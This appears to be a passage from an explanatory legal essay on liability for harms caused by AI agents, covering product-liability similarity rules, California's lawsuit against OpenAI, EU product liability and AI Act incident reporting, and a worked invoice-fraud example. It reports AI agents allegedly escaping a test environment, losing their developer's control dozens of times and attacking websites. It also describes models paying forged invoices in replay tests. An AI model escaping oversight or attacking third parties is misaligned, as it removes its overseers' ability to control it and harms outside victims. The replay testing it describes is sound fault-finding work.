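|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boston Scientific* | Membership of one production series | Not if the fault is in the weights and the prompt doesn't reliably suppress it | Yes, if the instance can no longer do the harm | Perhaps, but the fault may survive in the new weights |
| Substantial similarity | Likeness in whatever matters to the point in dispute | Yes, if the prompt caused the failure; less so when proving a warning | Yes, if the failure depended on the tool | Only if it changed the relevant behaviour |
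| Software recall | The faulty software version | Not by itself, unless the prompt is the faulty part | Only if the tool is part of the fault or its cure | Yes on paper, though the developer should test whether the fault remains |

A company could otherwise escape all of these rules by making a trivial change to each copy. The sensible way to test whether a change matters is to give the changed copy the same forged emails and count the payments it makes.

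### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. It calls the events at Hugging Face "OpenAI's attack". Under this approach, the company would be liable for the actions of hundreds of agents, regardless of how similar they were.

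The state focuses on what OpenAI knew and did. It alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that AI systems simply ran amok. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Like similar accidents in a product case, those incidents could help show that the company had been warned, even if they differed a good deal from the attack.

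Blycha and colleagues point out that in negligence law a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. They argue that an agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk. This would count against OpenAI if it argued that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. One break-in by an agent makes further break-ins foreseeable, including by agents with quite different instructions.

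The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state wants a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of gains, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. The two named defendants would together owe $5,000 if the attack were a single violation, $3.5 million if there were one for each of the roughly 700 agents involved, and $88 million if there were one for each of about 17,600 hostile actions. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who had heard false claims, not the number of claims. A court that followed this approach for the alleged misstatements would count members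 of the public rather than agents.

Other plaintiffs divide responsibility differently. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in a separate suit. In a private case, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) treats the AI as a product by alleging design defects and failure to warn. The rule on similar accidents would apply most directly to that case.

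### What European law requires

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, judges must consider how people can be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after release. The preamble keeps the *Boston Scientific* approach for products such as life-sustaining medical devices.

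A victim who cannot replay a model gets some help proving their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. Extensive fine-tuning could well count as a substantial modification.

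The client could not use the directive to recover the stolen $40,000, because only individuals can claim under it and it covers injury and damage to private property or data, not a business's financial losses. The client would have to rely on its contract with the firm or on national law.

The EU's AI Act adds duties to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk AI system must tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duties for general-purpose models began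 to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk systems start later, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them further.

These reports let a provider pool incidents across deployers, much as the firm pools alerts across its clients. The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder an inquiry into the cause. An invoice assistant is probably not a high-risk system under the act, so the firm should write similar duties into its contract with the developer.

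### When only the deployer's prompt causes the harm

Suppose the firm had added this line to its system prompt: "Treat an urgent email from a supplier's address as approved by the client." The firm is the deployer, and another company developed the model. The firm replays the theft and gets these invented results:

| Version | Payments to the thief |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62 of 100 runs |
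| Same prompt without the added line | 0 of 300 runs |
| Three other companies' models with the added line | 55 to 70 of 100 runs each |

The line caused the payment, and other models follow it about as readily. The developer's instructions had warned customers to confirm new bank details by telephone. On these facts the firm, not the developer, should bear the whole $40,000. The firm chose to include the line, could have removed it in a minute, and ignored the developer's warning. It can't pass the blame to the instance, just as Air Canada couldn't pass the blame to its chatbot.

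All thousand instances have the line, so the firm now knows that each of them is dangerous. If it leaves the line in place and a second client loses money, the first theft will be strong evidence against the firm. The theft is weak evidence against another company that uses the same weights without the line.

A consumer's claim under the EU directive could lead to the same division. A company might build a heating app on the model and instruct the model never to turn off a boiler in winter, even after a fault warning. If a boiler then overheats and burns down a family's home, the company is liable as the app's manufacturer. The model is a component, and even if it were defective, its developer would have a defence if the app was unsafe because of its own design.

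Suppose instead that the other three models had refused to pay even with the added line, and that twelve customers had already reported similar thefts to the developer, which warned nobody. The firm would still have written a reckless instruction, but the developer would have knowingly sold a model that was unusually easy to misuse. A court that divides losses by fault might make the firm pay $30,000 and the developer $10,000. It would base those shares on what each company knew and could have done, and could not calculate them from a replay rate.

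The developer may also have limited its liability by contract, or the court may not allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss. But a supplier of AI can sometimes be liable as its customer's agent. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 US ruling that let such a claim proceed against Workday, whose software screened job applicants for employers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. For now, the firm would be wise to specify in its contract who pays when a prompt and a weakness in the model cause a loss together.
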